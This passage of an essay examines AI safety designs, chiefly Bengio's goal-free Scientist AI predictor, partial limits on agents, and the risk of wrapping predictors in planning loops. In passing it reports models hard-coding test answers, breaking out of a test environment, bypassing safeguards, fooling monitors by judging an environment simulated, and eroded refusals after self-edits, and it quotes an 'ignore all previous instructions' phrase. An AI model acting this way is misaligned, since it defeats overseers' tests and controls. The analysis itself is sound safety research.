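On competition, Drexler replies that a new general agent would have to compete with many specialised services, each already excellent at its task and improving quickly. He makes an exception for fast tactical work and accepts that dangerous agents could emerge easily in such a world, perhaps unavoidably. The services would then have to help people defend themselves, so his proposal does not depend on everyone refraining from building agents.

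### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals. *The Scientist AI*, from his research organisation LawZero, divides agency into means of acting, goals and intelligence. Scientist AI restricts the first two and develops intelligence as far as possible.

Scientist AI is built around a predictor, Q, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead predicts which words are likely to come next, and so learns to imitate people who have goals, flatter or deceive.

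To avoid this, Scientist AI's training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a certain source wrote at a certain time. If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the data record only that the blogger wrote it. The predictor uses all the evidence to estimate whether the drug is safe.

Training must also not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazil footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays badly. If developers rewarded a system for predictions that later came true, it could likewise learn to make its predictions come true. Scientist AI trains only on a fixed collection of past data, so it gets no reward for changing the world to match its forecasts. It can still predict what would happen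 if someone acted on an answer.

A surrounding program uses these predictions to decide whether to release an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the added risk of a harmful event *H* as

Δ = logit Q(*H* | release) − logit Q(*H* | withhold)

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the program withholds the answer. The table shows how this works with α = 0.5.

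| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.18 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Release |

The last two rows show a weakness of this measure. With this threshold, the program blocks an answer that adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk and releases one that adds ten points. Small increases can also accumulate. Twelve answers that each add 0.4 on this measure would raise a risk of 1% to about 55%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole series of answers, but they have to assume that an ideal predictor would stay within it, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee this.

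### How strong the safety proof is

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers exceed the second limit even with the safeguard in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. After training, the share in every group is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the limit is 100%, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

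The proof is therefore only as strong as the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects and so should not favour dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If a plot needed 20 false assurances of safety, each with an independent 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 would be 10^−40.

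But a neural network's mistakes are often related. If it wrongly treats one substance as harmless, all 20 assurances about that substance could be false at once, so the probability of that happening is nearer to 1%. Sampling untrained networks would also be a hopeless way to measure R, because almost none of them fit the data well.

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that use the predictor as a component, or mistakes caused by too little data. There is also no finished method for separating facts from claims, since Bengio and colleagues specify only what such a method must achieve. LawZero expects the separation to help against planted instructions, because the predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote. That would address one danger of external memory, but the formal argument does not cover such attacks either.

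### What Scientist AI gives up

The predictor takes no actions, keeps no memory between questions and does not learn from the effects of its answers. It still has its knowledge and can still reason, and developers can train a new version when they have more data. The surrounding program may use other tools, but only according to explicit rules that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that Scientist AI would be outcompeted by arguing that the same training makes the predictor both accurate and safe, so safety need not reduce the quality of its answers. In their 2025 proposal, they add that Scientist AI could help researchers build even more intelligent systems, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents. But the design excludes training by reward for results in the world, the method that taught language models to search and keep notes in the experiments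 described earlier. According to the 2026 paper, competitive performance depends on further assumptions.

Customers who want agents could still use the predictor to supervise them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software update. The predictor estimates the consequences, and other controls verify the proposal independently. In this role, the predictor doesn't have to outperform the agent at the agent's task.

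Such a supervisor might have helped in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Scientist AI would treat that reasoning only as the model's claim and weigh it against the other evidence. However, the predictor would still have to judge correctly whether the environment was real, which several capable models failed to do.

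### Partial limits

A developer can also restrict one capacity and leave the rest of the agent as it is.

| Limit | What the agent gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Submitting forms, buying, uploading | Searching and reading |
| Memory wiped between tasks | Learning from earlier tasks | Notes during a task |
| Self-edits that people approve | Rapid, unattended changes | Improvements that pass review |
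| Automatic blocking | Actions that a monitor considers risky | All other actions |

Read-only access would have prevented the false police tip and the malicious upload, but it would not have stopped models from taking data without paying, which only involved reading. The restriction also has to be enforced technically, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite being told to stop before the final step, because it expected another confirmation page.

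Wiping the customer-service agent's memory after each task would have stopped its refund habit from carrying over to later tasks, but it would also have erased everything useful. Shao and colleagues tried a milder measure, telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. This reduced unsafe behaviour in the 40 test cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. A developer could instead delete only the entries from untrusted websites, if the memory records each entry's source.

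Reading the code may not be enough to review an agent's edits to itself. A reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's three attempts per task, but a test with 100 harmful requests would have revealed the fall in refusals from 36% to 6%, which is far too large to be due to chance. Gradual changes are harder to catch. If each edit lowered the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison with the previous version would detect the change, but the rate would fall by 20 points over 200 edits. Reviewers should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

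Anthropic has cut off live internet access until it can establish that its safeguards work reliably, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests, but this is weak evidence that they would stop cases nobody has seen yet.

Partial limits put a developer at the least competitive disadvantage, because it can apply them only where the risk is high and keep selling a capable agent. The same flexibility makes them easy to remove when a rival offers fewer restrictions. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development, which would reduce the advantage of moving first.

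### Predictors inside agents

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers cannot simply decide to build a tool, because they do not design a model's behaviour directly, and training it to be more effective also makes it more like an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, although neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

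Bengio agrees with much of this diagnosis, and he proposes changing the training to try to remove the cause. The objection is therefore stronger against Karnofsky's tools and Drexler's services if developers train them in the usual way and only restrict how people use them.

Critics also point out that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by adding a short outer program, like the loop Tallinn described to Karnofsky. The program queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow for such uses, but whoever writes the program can leave out the safeguard.

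Some supporters of predictors think people will probably turn them into agents by adding an outer program, and still prefer this to training an agent as a whole. The goal would be in the outer program, where people could read and change it, and the predictor would have no goal of its own. People can likewise plan something without wanting to do it, as when they work out how a burglar might enter their house.

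But a planner can find errors in a safeguard that an ordinary user would never encounter. If it considers a million plans, half of them dangerous, and the safeguard wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, fifty dangerous plans get through. If dangerous shortcuts are the fastest way to reach the goal, the planner may choose one of those fifty over all the safe plans. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their argument does not need such a definition because training the predictor never involves searching for gaps in the definition, though a planner built around the predictor would search for them.
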